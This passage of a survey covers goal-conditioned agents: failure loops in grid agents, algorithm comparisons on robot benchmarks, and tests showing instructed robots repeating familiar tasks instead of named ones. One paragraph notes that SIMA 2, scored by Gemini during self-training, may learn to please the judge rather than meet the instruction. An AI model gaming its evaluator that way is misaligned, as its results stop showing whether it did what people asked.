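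This may be why HIQL did much better with camera images than with exact measurements of the same scene. It placed a single cube correctly 89% of the time from images but only 15% from measurements, although the images contain no extra information. In the image version, training the policy also adjusts the code, which should preserve differences that matter for choosing actions. Park and colleagues suspect the codes are responsible. But they report that adjusting the code in the same way didn't help with exact measurements, so the adjustment can't be the full explanation.

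A goal code can also contain irrelevant detail. An OGBench goal is a complete state, including the angle of every joint, but success in a maze depends only on the robot's position. The agent has to learn which parts of the goal it can ignore.

### Loops

All these problems lead to wrong values, but a small error doesn't always cause failure. Whether the agent fails depends on where it ends up when it follows its values step after step. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, studied this in an eight-by-eight grid with no obstacles, where an agent receives a reward only for reaching its goal.

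Dash trained 20 agents that differed only in their random seed. Their success rates over all combinations of start and goal ranged from 26% to 67%, with an average of 44%. When agents got extra practice at goals along the edges of the grid, which are harder, the average barely changed, to 46%, and the range was 15% to 70%. This suggests that uneven practice wasn't the main cause of the failures.

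During testing, the agent always moves to the cell it rates most highly, and the grid has no randomness. For a given goal, each cell therefore leads to exactly one next cell. There are only 64 cells, so the agent must eventually reach the goal or return to a cell it has already visited. If it returns, it repeats the same moves forever. Dash calls the places where journeys end "attractors". An attractor can be the goal, another cell where the agent gets stuck, or a loop. The cells that lead to an attractor are its basin.

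A loop can form in the five-cell corridor when the goal is cell 5. The true values of cells 1 to 4 are 0.66, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90. Suppose the network overestimates cell 2 at 0.86 and underestimates cell 4 at 0.84. From cell 3, the agent steps left to cell 2 because 0.86 is higher than 0.84. From cell 2, it steps right to cell 3 because 0.81 is higher than 0.66. It repeats these two steps forever, and an agent that starts in cell 1 enters the same loop. Only an agent that starts in cell 4 reaches the goal, so the two errors reduce the success rate across the four starting cells from 100% to 25%.

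Dash found that a simple check identifies most of the failing goals. An agent can enter a goal only from a neighbouring cell, so Dash measured the share of those cells from which the agent steps into the goal. If the share is zero, an agent that starts elsewhere can never reach it. Dash flagged goals with a share of one half or less. About 92% of the flagged goals had low success rates, and the check caught about 93% of all goals with low success rates.

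The check misses failures like the one in the corridor. Cell 5 has only one neighbour, cell 4, and the agent steps from there into the goal, so the share is 100%. To find such failures, Dash had to trace the paths from every cell and see which ended in other attractors.

This describes how agents fail, but not why training gave them the wrong values. It also requires a world small enough to list every state and an agent that never acts at random. A little randomness can free an agent from a loop. For a drawing task in OGBench, Park and colleagues let the trained policies choose their actions partly at random because this helped keep them from getting stuck.

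### How much depends on the algorithm?

When an agent fails at a goal, the goal may be hard, or the training method may be poor. One way to find out is to change the method and keep everything else the same. On a Lights Out puzzle with four by four buttons, Jeon and Lee obtained these results from the same recordings:

| Method | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
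| IQL | 33% | 0% | 58% | 22% | 29% | 28% |
| TRL | 47% | 17% | 38% | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| DCRL | 94% | 34% | 85% | 77% | 76% | 73% |

DCRL roughly doubled TRL's success rate on every goal, so most of TRL's failures came from the algorithm and not from missing data or an impossible goal. But DCRL's success rate still varied between goals. Goal 2 was the worst for all three methods, and DCRL failed at it about two-thirds of the time.

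Changing one setting in an algorithm can change which goals an agent reaches. On the four-by-six puzzle, Jeon and Lee varied how many steps ahead a standard value-learning method looked in the recordings. At 5 steps, it reached goal 2 in 70% of attempts and goal 3 in 5%. At 50 steps, it reached goal 2 in 27% and goal 3 in 68%. Neither result alone is enough to tell which goal is harder.

The form of the policy can matter more than how it learns values. In the large point maze, ordinary imitation averaged 25% and DCRL averaged 50%. FBC averaged 71%, although it also only imitates. The main difference is that FBC can represent several distinct actions for the same situation. If the agent turns left at a junction in half of the recordings and right in the other half, an ordinary imitator may average the two and head for the wall between them, while FBC can choose either turn. FBC had no advantage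 over ordinary imitation with the four-legged robot in the large maze, where both averaged 22%.

Every method did poorly on some other goals. None of the 13 methods scored more than 12% on goal 4 of the two-cube task, although several scored over 70% on the first three. More data helps with the cubes, but more for some goals than others. With three cubes and Park and colleagues' standard three million steps of recordings, the best of six methods averaged 4%. With 100 million steps, even a one-step method averaged 52%, although some other settings had changed too. DCRL averaged 77% with its best setting. It reached every goal at least 83% of the time except the rotation of the three cubes, which it reached 42% of the time.

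Rotating the cubes requires more planning than moving them one at a time, since every cube's target position starts out occupied. Methods that plan in stages seem to have an advantage. With four cubes, SHARSA, which chooses intermediate goals and then pursues them, averaged 74% success against DCRL's 37%. But SHARSA's success ranged from 100% on two goals to 34% on another.

A low score on a goal reveals little about the goal until researchers have tried several different methods on it, because much of the difference in success between goals in these experiments disappears with a better algorithm or more data. The difference that remains is mostly on goals that require a different kind of behavior, such as first moving an object away from its target.

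### What an average conceals

Published results usually give one number for each task, averaged over its goals, which can hide large differences between goals. FBC averaged 20% on the three-cube task because it almost always reached one goal and never reached the others. IQL also averaged 20% on a large puzzle, where it solved the first goal every time but never solved the other four. In a medium-sized humanoid maze, a standard method averaged 60%, but its scores on the individual goals were 95%, 94%, 8%, 8% and 97%.

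Testing on a single goal is even riskier, and researchers often did so before OGBench. In an older benchmark where the four-legged robot had one fixed start and goal, IQL succeeded 64% of the time and QRL 37%. In OGBench's version of the same maze, with five goals, IQL scored 34% and QRL 75%. Park and colleagues present this as a warning against testing on one goal, but the recordings also differed, so the number of goals may not explain the whole reversal.

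Five goals are a small sample. Dash's grid was small enough to test all 4,032 pairs of different start and goal cells, but testing every pair isn't possible for a robot with continuous joint angles.

Averages over training runs can mislead in the same way. QRL averaged 40% success on goal 3 of the point maze, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across eight runs. Success rates can vary that much only if nearly all of them are close to 0% or 100%, so some of the trained agents almost always reached the goal and the rest almost never did.

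## How are agents built to take their goal in words?

A goal in OGBench is a complete state, including the angle of every joint. Most people couldn't write one out for a kitchen robot, but they could write "peel the vegetables". In the notation π(a | s, g), this instruction replaces the target state as g, but the network can't use the words until training connects them to what it can sense and do. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on capable and verifiable robots, calls a task grounded only when the expressions in the instruction are tied to the relevant objects and conditions around the robot.

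Engineers build agents that take goals in words in three main ways. They train a network to imitate people carrying out instructions, reward a network for achieving a huge number of stated goals, or start with a language model that already follows instructions and give it a way to act. Many recent systems combine these methods.

### Imitating people who follow instructions

Most robots that take instructions learn from recordings. A person operates the robot by remote control while a computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands, and someone labels the recording with an instruction. Each training example consists of an observation o, an instruction ℓ and the operator's action a. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), where π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability the network assigns to the operator's action. There is no reward function, so the network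 learns what people do when asked to put a carrot on a plate but gets no score for whether the carrot ends up there.

A network trained only on such recordings would learn only the words in them. In 2023, Google avoided this limit with RT-2, by taking a model that had already learned from text and images and training it to output robot actions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could do many tasks without special training for each. Researchers call systems like RT-2 vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

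π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combines a vision-language model of about 4 billion parameters with a smaller network of 860 million, the action expert. It takes in images from up to four cameras (including some from the past few seconds), the robot's joint positions, text and, optionally, pictures of the desired outcome. It outputs a block of 50 joint commands. The action expert produces this block by starting from random numbers and refining them in five steps, so it can represent several distinct ways of making the same movement instead of averaging them.

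With the instruction "peel vegetables", the system works like this:

1. A second network of the same design takes the instruction and the current images and outputs the next subtask, "pick up the peeler".
2. An image generator takes the current images and the subtask and produces pictures of what the cameras should show once the gripper holds the peeler.
3. The system combines the instruction, the subtask and the pictures into one prompt. The prompt also requests a speed of 8,000 steps for the whole job (160 seconds at 50 steps per second), a quality of 5 out of 5 and no mistakes.
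4. The action expert outputs 50 joint commands, enough for one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the network computes a new block from the latest images.
5. When the peeler is in the gripper, the second network outputs a new subtask, and the image generator draws new pictures. It also redraws them every four seconds if the subtask hasn't changed.

The instructions include requests for speed and quality because the training data include slow, clumsy and failed attempts. Ai and colleagues labelled these recordings with their length, quality and any mistakes, so that a bad attempt at peeling is accurately described as a bad one. This labelling is close to hindsight relabelling. When the researchers added lower-quality recordings of laundry folding, a network trained with the labels kept improving, while one trained without the labels could get worse.

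The same weights serve every instruction, so a new goal needs no new part of the network. The recordings must still cover the movements the goal requires, although those movements may have been recorded in pursuit of other goals. Without such recordings, an agent can't learn by imitation. Li and colleagues trained their humanoid by reinforcement learning because nobody had large collections of whole-body movements with the command for each joint.

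Recordings may also limit what the network learns about language. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran vision-language-action models (VLAs) in a simulator and gave them a written correction after each failed attempt, covering details such as where to grasp. Three general-purpose models succeeded on 12.8% of second attempts with a correction, 11.8% with the opposite advice, and 28.2% with no correction and a different random seed. The models could often carry out the instruction but couldn't use advice about how to do it.

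The researchers suspect that the labels cause this problem. An arm may approach a carrot, grasp it and carry it while the label stays "put the carrot on the plate" throughout, so the network may use the sentence mainly to identify the task and rely on the images to choose its movements. To test this explanation, they trained models on the same recordings with a description of each part. The robots then moved in the direction given by a correction about 84% of the time, up from 53%, but their success rates did not consistently rise. If a robot's training recordings always show the same task in a given scene, it may even ignore which task the instruction names.

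### Rewarding an agent for many stated goals

Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but it needs a way to score every goal. DeepMind's XLand, a collection of three-dimensional worlds with ramps, coloured objects and up to three players, meets this need by building goals from conditions that a simulator can check. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) wrote each goal as a formula rather than an English sentence. The formula uses "and", "or" and "not" to join basic conditions such as being near or on something, seeing it or holding it.

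Suppose the goal is to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Each alternative scores 1 if all its conditions are true and 0 otherwise, and the reward at each step is the higher of the two scores. If the agent stands beside the yellow sphere with empty hands and sees an empty-handed opponent, the first alternative scores 0 and the second scores 1, so the reward is 1. The agent receives this formula as input, and its success is measured by the same formula.

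The structure of the formula also constrains the values. If an agent could satisfy A for at most 500 steps of an episode and B for at most 300, "A or B" must be worth at least 500 steps and "A and B" at most 300. Stooke and colleagues built the rule for "or" into the network. One part of the network stores a memory of what the agent has seen, without access to the goal. Another part encodes the goal and uses it to select relevant information from that memory, both for the whole goal and for each alternative. If an alternative has a higher estimated value than the whole goal, the agent acts on that alternative.

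In one test, an agent had three ways to earn a reward. It was carrying a black pyramid to an orange floor, which was one of them, when a yellow sphere came into view. Putting the pyramid near the sphere was another. The estimated value of that option rose, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

The agent therefore uses the same memory and movement skills for every goal. It has to learn the meaning of each basic condition separately, but can then try combinations it has not seen before. This matters because even 100 conditions give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

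The training system also selected which goals to practise, keeping a task only if the agent did clearly better on it than a player moving at random but had not yet mastered it. Early in training, the agent also had to achieve a goal and then undo it, so it was rewarded in turn for g and for "not g". This stopped it from settling into one rewarding state. Without these methods, an agent trained from scratch learned nothing useful.

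The test set contained 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 held-out pairs of worlds and games with seven sets of other players. The final agent earned reward on at least one of 900 steps in 95% of the tasks, including every task that a human could solve. The tasks it failed were all impossible, such as making an opponent pick something up. In a more demanding test, the agent played 42 games it had not seen in training, which the researchers designed by hand and which included Capture the Flag. It averaged 585 rewarded steps per episode, at least 65% of the best possible score.

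When the agent did poorly at a new game, about 30 minutes of further training often improved its play greatly, while an agent trained from scratch on that game often failed completely. XLand has a huge number of possible goals, but they are all built from a fixed set of conditions. Those conditions don't include doors or food, so no formula can express the goal of opening a door or finding food.

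### Starting from a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text, from the text before it. This training alone doesn't make it follow instructions. Given "List three uses for a brick", it might continue with "List three uses for a paper clip", as if completing a worksheet. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on many instructions paired with good responses. They usually then use reinforcement learning to favour responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. In the notation of a goal-conditioned policy, the instruction is g, the text so far is s and the next token is a.

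Developers turn such a model into an agent by having it write commands, such as a web search or a file edit, in a fixed format that software can carry out. The software adds the results to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next command. Lee recounts that OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-3 to a chatbot that followed instructions, and that developers needed a couple more to add tool use and the other techniques behind today's agents.

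This design shares almost everything across goals, because the model learns about language and the world before anyone gives it an objective. For work done in text, a new goal may require only a new sentence, but controlling a body takes more. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) had two of Google's Gemini models play video games by writing keyboard and mouse commands. Even after considerable work on the prompts, the smaller model succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and the larger one at 7.0%. The main thing they lacked was the ability to act on an instruction, which their general training had not provided.

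One remedy is to train the language model to act. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in many games, and SIMA 2 is a version rebuilt around the smaller Gemini model. SIMA 2 receives the screen image and an instruction, and it outputs text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. Most of its training data came from people playing. Some players described their actions afterwards, which is hindsight relabelling done by hand, while others followed live instructions from a partner. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that each combined a saved game, an instruction and a program to check for success.

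This training weakened some of the model's other abilities. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test. The team calls these losses modest, but they show that even a large network can lose skill at one kind of goal as it gains skill at another.

A language model can also decide what to do and leave the movements to another system. In one demonstration, the larger Gemini model watched the game at intervals and sent written instructions to SIMA 2. Together they built a campfire by following a diagram of the steps. *MotorMind* (2026) describes a similar division for robots, in which a general vision-language model with no robot training chooses from ready-made movements.

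Dividing the work this way can greatly reduce what a robot must learn for a new goal. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when asked to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps, such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used the person's instructions to train the network that chooses subtasks. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well on its own as it had with a coach. Nobody had to record new movements, because the robot essentially only had to learn which instruction to follow next.

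### How well do they handle new instructions and places?

*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as DeepMind's current instruction-following game agent. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives its overall success rate as 65%, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people.

The more informative tests used two games that were not in SIMA 2's game training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 out of 50 types, while the first SIMA completed tasks of two types. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the first SIMA's. People who had never played these games also struggled, succeeding on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks.

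Minecraft wasn't entirely new to SIMA 2, because Gemini had learned from the web, which has a lot of material about the game. ASKA is a better test because it only became available in 2024, but many of the skills it requires, such as gathering wood and using menus, resemble those in the training games.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, in rooms cluttered enough to allow many other actions. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than the company's two previous models did. Across all their experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The researchers say they can't be sure which tasks are really new, because the training data contain so many scenes that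 some may be similar.

Variety in the data seems to make the new tasks possible. Removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks lowered performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

One of the new combinations was folding a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all the folding data came from a smaller robot. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators who were also new to folding shirts with these arms succeeded 80.6% of the time over 30 attempts. Strictly speaking, this is a new task rather than a new goal, because the robot changed but the instruction stayed the same.

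On simple jobs that robots have practised, reliability can be much higher. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports that Generalist's GEN-1 model averaged 99% on several of them in April 2026, up from 64% for the previous version. For new jobs, extra training is still normal. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published in October, describes a service in which customers upload their own data and fine-tune one of the company's latest models for each application. Customers would have little need for fine-tuning if the models could reliably do any job from an instruction alone.

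### What words add to a target state, and what they cost

A sentence can describe a goal that many different outcomes would satisfy, which a single target state cannot do. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to pick up the object they would use to eat soup, a request that any spoon in any position would satisfy. SIMA 2 went to a red house when told to find one the colour of a ripe tomato. It also followed instructions in French and Chinese, although its game training was all in English. In these cases, the agent combined the language model's knowledge of words with its own training in how to act.

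A goal given in words can also forbid things along the way. A target state can't, because it describes only where to end up. XLand's formulas are more expressive but still describe one moment at a time. Suppose the goal is to be near the purple sphere and not on the red floor. A direct route across the red floor takes 20 steps, and a detour takes 60. Neither earns a reward until the agent reaches the sphere, so crossing the red floor loses no reward. Out of 900 steps, the direct route leaves 880 that earn a reward, and the detour leaves 840. The instruction "Go to the purple sphere and never step on the red floor" rules out the direct route. To enforce it, the state would need to include a record of past steps, as it did for opening doors in order. An agent trained by imitation would need recordings of people following such a rule.

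Instructions in words are flexible, but they can be ambiguous. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, and it is hard to describe exactly what a neatly folded shirt looks like. SIMA 2 can respond to an unclear request by asking a question. The pictures that π0.7 receives also help, because they turn the sentence back into something like a target state. They improved its performance on unusual instructions and made training much faster, since the network only had to work out which movements lead from one image to the next. Generalist's GEN-1.5 can take its goal from a demonstration instead of words. According to Li, a person demonstrates a task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot attempts it with the objects in new positions. A demonstration that short can't teach a robot to grasp, so it mainly indicates which task the person wants from among those the robot can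 almost do already.

It is also harder to tell whether an agent has done what a sentence asked. An XLand formula can be used directly to test whether the goal has been met, but most sentences provide no such test. For some tasks in commercial games, the SIMA Team used software to detect messages on the screen. For others, they had five people watch each video of the agent, because raters did not always agree.

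To train SIMA 2 further without human help, the team had Gemini watch each attempt and score it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter, and after several rounds of training it passed them all. Gemini also judged these results, however, and an agent trained this way learns to do what Gemini scores highly, which may not be what the instruction meant. A less circular test measured how far an agent trained on its own attempts could progress in the game. With a person giving the instructions, it built a shelter within an hour, well beyond the point the original SIMA 2 reached.

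## Do instructed robots act on the instruction or on the scene?

A robot that picks up the bottle when told to may be following the instruction, or it may do the same thing whenever it sees that table. Its success rate can't distinguish the two, so researchers use counterfactual instructions, which name a different but feasible task in the same scene. In several tests of vision-language-action models (VLAs), most robots given such an instruction carried out the familiar task instead, often skilfully.

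### When the scene gives the task away

Suppose a VLA learns by imitation from 200 recordings:

| Scene | Instruction | Operator's action | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cabinet | "Open the cabinet" | Pulls the handle | 100 |
| A bottle | "Pick up the bottle" | Grasps the bottle | 100 |

A policy could match these recordings perfectly by following the instruction, or by opening any cabinet and picking up any bottle regardless of the instruction. Training scores only how well a policy matches the operator's actions, so both policies would get the same score.

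Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the problem with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v)

Here v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction, in bits, that remains after seeing the image, and H(ℓ | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the action too. In the toy dataset, the image determines the instruction, so both terms are zero and the instruction adds no information about the action. Someone who couldn't see the image would learn one bit from the instruction, but the image makes that bit redundant.

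A dataset might also include a scene with both a cabinet and a bottle. If each instruction accompanies half of the scene's recordings, the instruction adds one bit of information to the image, and a policy that uses only the image can be right at most half the time. If the operator opened the cabinet in 90% of the recordings, the instruction adds only 0.47 bits, and a policy that always opens the cabinet is right 90% of the time. A few recordings of the other task therefore do little to train the policy to use the instruction.

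Real datasets tend towards this pattern because operators usually record one task many times in one place. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates that knowing the starting scene in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, leaves an average of only 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the task. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit of VLA training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

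These figures describe the recordings, not the trained network. A VLA starts from a model that already connects words with objects, so it could still learn to follow instructions that it doesn't need. Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### Taking the instruction away

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without any instructions and tested it on 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on the four suites of LIBERO:

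| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene goes with one task. The ten tasks in the Goal suite share a single scene, so a policy given no instructions should succeed at most about one time in ten, and the measured success rate was almost exactly that.

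The result was less clear with more varied data. On two large collections of real recordings, the model without instructions had a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the instructed model. In simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings, the model without instructions failed almost completely, while the instructed model succeeded 55.2% of the time. Lian and colleagues treat this as more evidence of a shortcut, but it also suggests that the instructed model had learned something useful from the words.

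A model that never received instructions shows only that a benchmark can be passed without them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary VLAs use instructions by removing them at test time from models that had been trained with them. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. π0.5 and π0 are earlier models from the company that made π0.7.

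In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The robot still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, with almost the same movements. It didn't respond closely to the image either. When the researchers replaced the dressing with a can of soup, the robot grasped the soup, and when they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper on empty air. These are individual examples, but they suggest that "acting on the scene" can mean recognising a familiar layout and repeating the movement that went with it.

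Meaningless text can change a robot's behaviour. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, gave the policy π0.5 random sentences, and its success at the original tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO's Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal suite. An unfamiliar sentence can disrupt a policy even if the policy never used the meaning of the familiar one. A drop in success therefore shows that the words affect the robot's movements, but not that the robot would do a different task if asked.

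### Asking for a different task

To test that, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which has 50 counterfactual tasks in LIBERO scenes. Some involve objects that were only part of the background in training, and others involve longer tasks or entirely new objects. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the robot finished the named task, and whether it finished the original training task instead:

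| Model | Touched the named object | Finished the named task | Finished the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0 depended heavily on having an instruction, since it scored only 18.5% without one, but it still finished the old task almost five times as often as the named one. These robots haven't lost their skill. They apply it to the wrong objective, which is a form of goal misgeneralisation.

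Some of the new tasks were hard even without the familiar object in the scene. To measure how much that object contributed to the failures, the researchers removed it, which made the old task impossible, and gave the same counterfactual instructions. Average success across the three models doubled from 20% to 40%. The robots could therefore do many of the tasks they had failed when the object was present, but they still failed most of the time without it.

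To make it less likely that the robots would fail for lack of skill, Jiang and colleagues chose alternative objects that the robots had learned to handle in other scenes. In simulation, their four models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the models were world-action models, which also learn to predict future images, but this extra training didn't solve the problem. On a physical robot, π0.5 went for the original object 80.8% of the time and the named one 10.8%. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 went for the original object 94.2% of the time and the named one 4.2%.

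The instruction does reach the network. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these identified the newly named object with high accuracy, even though the robot usually went for the old one. In some cases, the network's attention for the new object's name remained on the old object in the image. An agent can contain information without using it to choose its actions, as with the world models that Richens and colleagues recovered from agents' choices.

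Robots respond to some parts of an instruction more than others. Hou and Zhao found that π0.5 succeeded at 93.8% of LIBERO's original tasks but only 21.4% of new tasks in the same scenes. When the new instruction named a different object to pick up, it succeeded 29.3% of the time. When only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove, it failed in all 260 attempts, even though it had to pick up the same object as before and could already perform most of the movement reliably.

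### Wrong choices and clumsy movements

A robot that reaches for the right cup and drops it has understood more than one that picks up the wrong cup, but both score zero on a test of success. RoboFollow separately scores whether the robot chooses the right object, place or action at each stage (intent) and whether it completes that stage (execution).

Guo and colleagues also removed the shortcut from the training data. Their 75 training tasks share six starting scenes, which leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task. They then tested nine models at four levels. These are the results for π0.5, the best of them, averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks:

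| Level | Change from training | Intent | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 92% | 90% |
| L1 | Objects change places | 56% | 53% |
| L2 | Familiar words in new combinations | 39% | 36% |
| L3 | Both | 36% | 33% |

The two scores fall together, so most of the lost performance comes from choosing the wrong thing rather than failing to carry out the right choice. The intent score averaged 12% over all levels when the instruction was empty, compared with 56% normally, so this model clearly depended on its instructions, unlike the models trained on one task per scene.

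A robot can depend on an instruction without understanding it. On instructions about spatial relations, π0's intent score fell from 98% to 0% when the objects changed places but the instructions stayed the same. This would be expected if the model treated each instruction as a label for a remembered movement. Similarly, an agent in the five-cell corridor could learn that "goal 5" means "take four steps right", which works only from cell 1.

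Better knowledge of language and images wasn't enough to fix this. Guo and colleagues asked two vision-language models 20 questions about the objects in one group of scenes. The model inside the fine-tuned π0.5 answered three correctly, and a stronger model, Qwen3-VL, answered 19. But when the objects changed places, a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL scored only 6% for intent, compared with 76% for π0.5 trained on the same tasks. The policies also used different components to produce movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model, but it shows that a robot can fail to act on distinctions that its underlying model can describe.

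### What to do and how to do it

An instruction can also specify how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to hold. A robot could be good at choosing the right task and still be bad at following these details. Park and colleagues found that written corrections after a failure didn't help robots, even those using two models designed to follow task instructions more closely.

In most tasks, a robot can ignore advice about how to move and still succeed. The researchers therefore built SIMPLER-IN, a set of tasks in which the instruction contains something the robot can't see or infer. In one task, a transparent barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction specifies which side to approach from. In another, it specifies which end of the carrot to grasp, and in the third, which half of a towel to put a spoon on.

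Publicly released models picked up the carrot in 14.2% of the barrier trials, but each time the gripper passed over the barrier instead of taking the instructed route. In the other two tasks, they followed the instruction in 54.5% and 52.5% of their successful attempts, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. Models trained with a description of each part of a movement did no better. The descriptions mostly covered directions such as left and up and rarely mentioned parts of objects, so what the models learned about directions didn't extend to other kinds of instruction.

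### The same problem in driving

In driving, two actions are often equally safe, and only the passenger's request decides between them. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on pairs of such requests. From the same starting conditions, the passenger asks the car to turn left in one run and to go straight in another. A car that always turns left succeeds at half the requests but never at both in a pair.

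In simulation, each model attempted 64 pairs of requests in three wordings, for a total of 192 pairs and 384 runs. LMDrive had the highest success rate on single requests, 12.2%, but never completed both requests in a pair. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each did so twice. Across the six main models, in 93.2% of successful runs the model failed the other request in the pair.

Low success rates alone would produce something similar to that last figure, so it is not strong evidence of a fixed habit. Alpamayo 1.5 succeeded in 8% of its runs. If its successes were spread at random, about 92% of them would have no successful counterpart, and the actual figure was 87%. LMDrive is a better example of a habit because it completed 14 requests in all three wordings but never completed the alternative to any of them.

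A test on recorded road scenes gives more direct evidence. For 441 pairs of requests, the reference routes differed by almost 4 metres on average. The routes predicted by four driving models differed by only 18 to 36 centimetres when the request changed, so the request had very little effect on the predicted routes.

Ordinary driving scores don't reveal this. In simulations reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, stayed on the road and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along its route, but it completed none of the 30 pairs. In one scene it didn't change to the left lane when asked, but it still scored 100 for progress, the same as when it was asked to keep its lane.

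### Several instructions for each scene

The most direct remedy is to record different tasks in the same scene, so that the scene alone doesn't determine the task. Fang and colleagues tried this on a physical robot with 20 demonstrations of each familiar task and up to two of each alternative. On four alternative tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of them, 8 with one each and 22 with two each. A few examples can make a large difference when the alternative requires similar movements.

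The gains were smaller with more tasks. When Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on one new task, its success rate rose from 3.75% to 90%, but a policy can do this by memorising the new task in place of the old. Training on five new tasks and one old one raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%, though a policy that ignored the instructions could have reached 20% on five tasks in one scene. When they added LIBERO's other original tasks to the training data, success fell to 4%. They fine-tuned only a small set of added weights on a single graphics card, so larger training runs might do better.

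Recording every alternative is expensive, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generated them instead. For example, where a robot had turned right towards a hallway, a vision-language model proposed a different instruction, to go to a door on the left, and a matching simpler command, "turn left". A separate policy, trained only on simple commands, then supplied the movement. The new instruction and movement became an extra training example for the same image.

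Human judges found only about 70% of the generated examples accurate, but training on them still roughly doubled success on real robots in both navigation and object handling. In the handling tests, the examples helped only when the scene contained other objects the robot could have picked up. This is expected, because without those objects the scene already determines the task.

π0.7's varied training data may have reduced the problem, but Guo and colleagues didn't test that model. Most of the evidence here comes from older models fine-tuned on small sets of tasks, so it may overstate the problem in the best current robots.

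### Strengthening the effect of the words

Fang and colleagues also developed a method that needs no new recordings, Counterfactual Action Guidance. At each step it computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Suppose a policy without an instruction would move the gripper 10 cm right, towards the familiar cup. Told to take a bowl on the left, it moves only 4 cm right. The instruction has shifted the action 6 cm in the correct direction, which is not far enough. With ω = 1.5, the gripper moves 1 cm right, and with ω = 3, it moves 8 cm left. A larger ω can also push the gripper past its target, and the researchers found that too much guidance made movements less accurate.

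The method worked best when a separate model, trained without instructions, supplied the first action. On LIBERO-CF, it raised π0.5's success rate at the named task from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered the rate at which π0.5 finished the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Much of that drop therefore reflects an increase in runs where the robot finished neither task. On a physical robot, success rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

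LangForce acts during training. The model processes each example twice, once with access to the image alone and once with access to the instruction as well. Its objective includes a term based on the ratio between the two resulting probabilities of the action:

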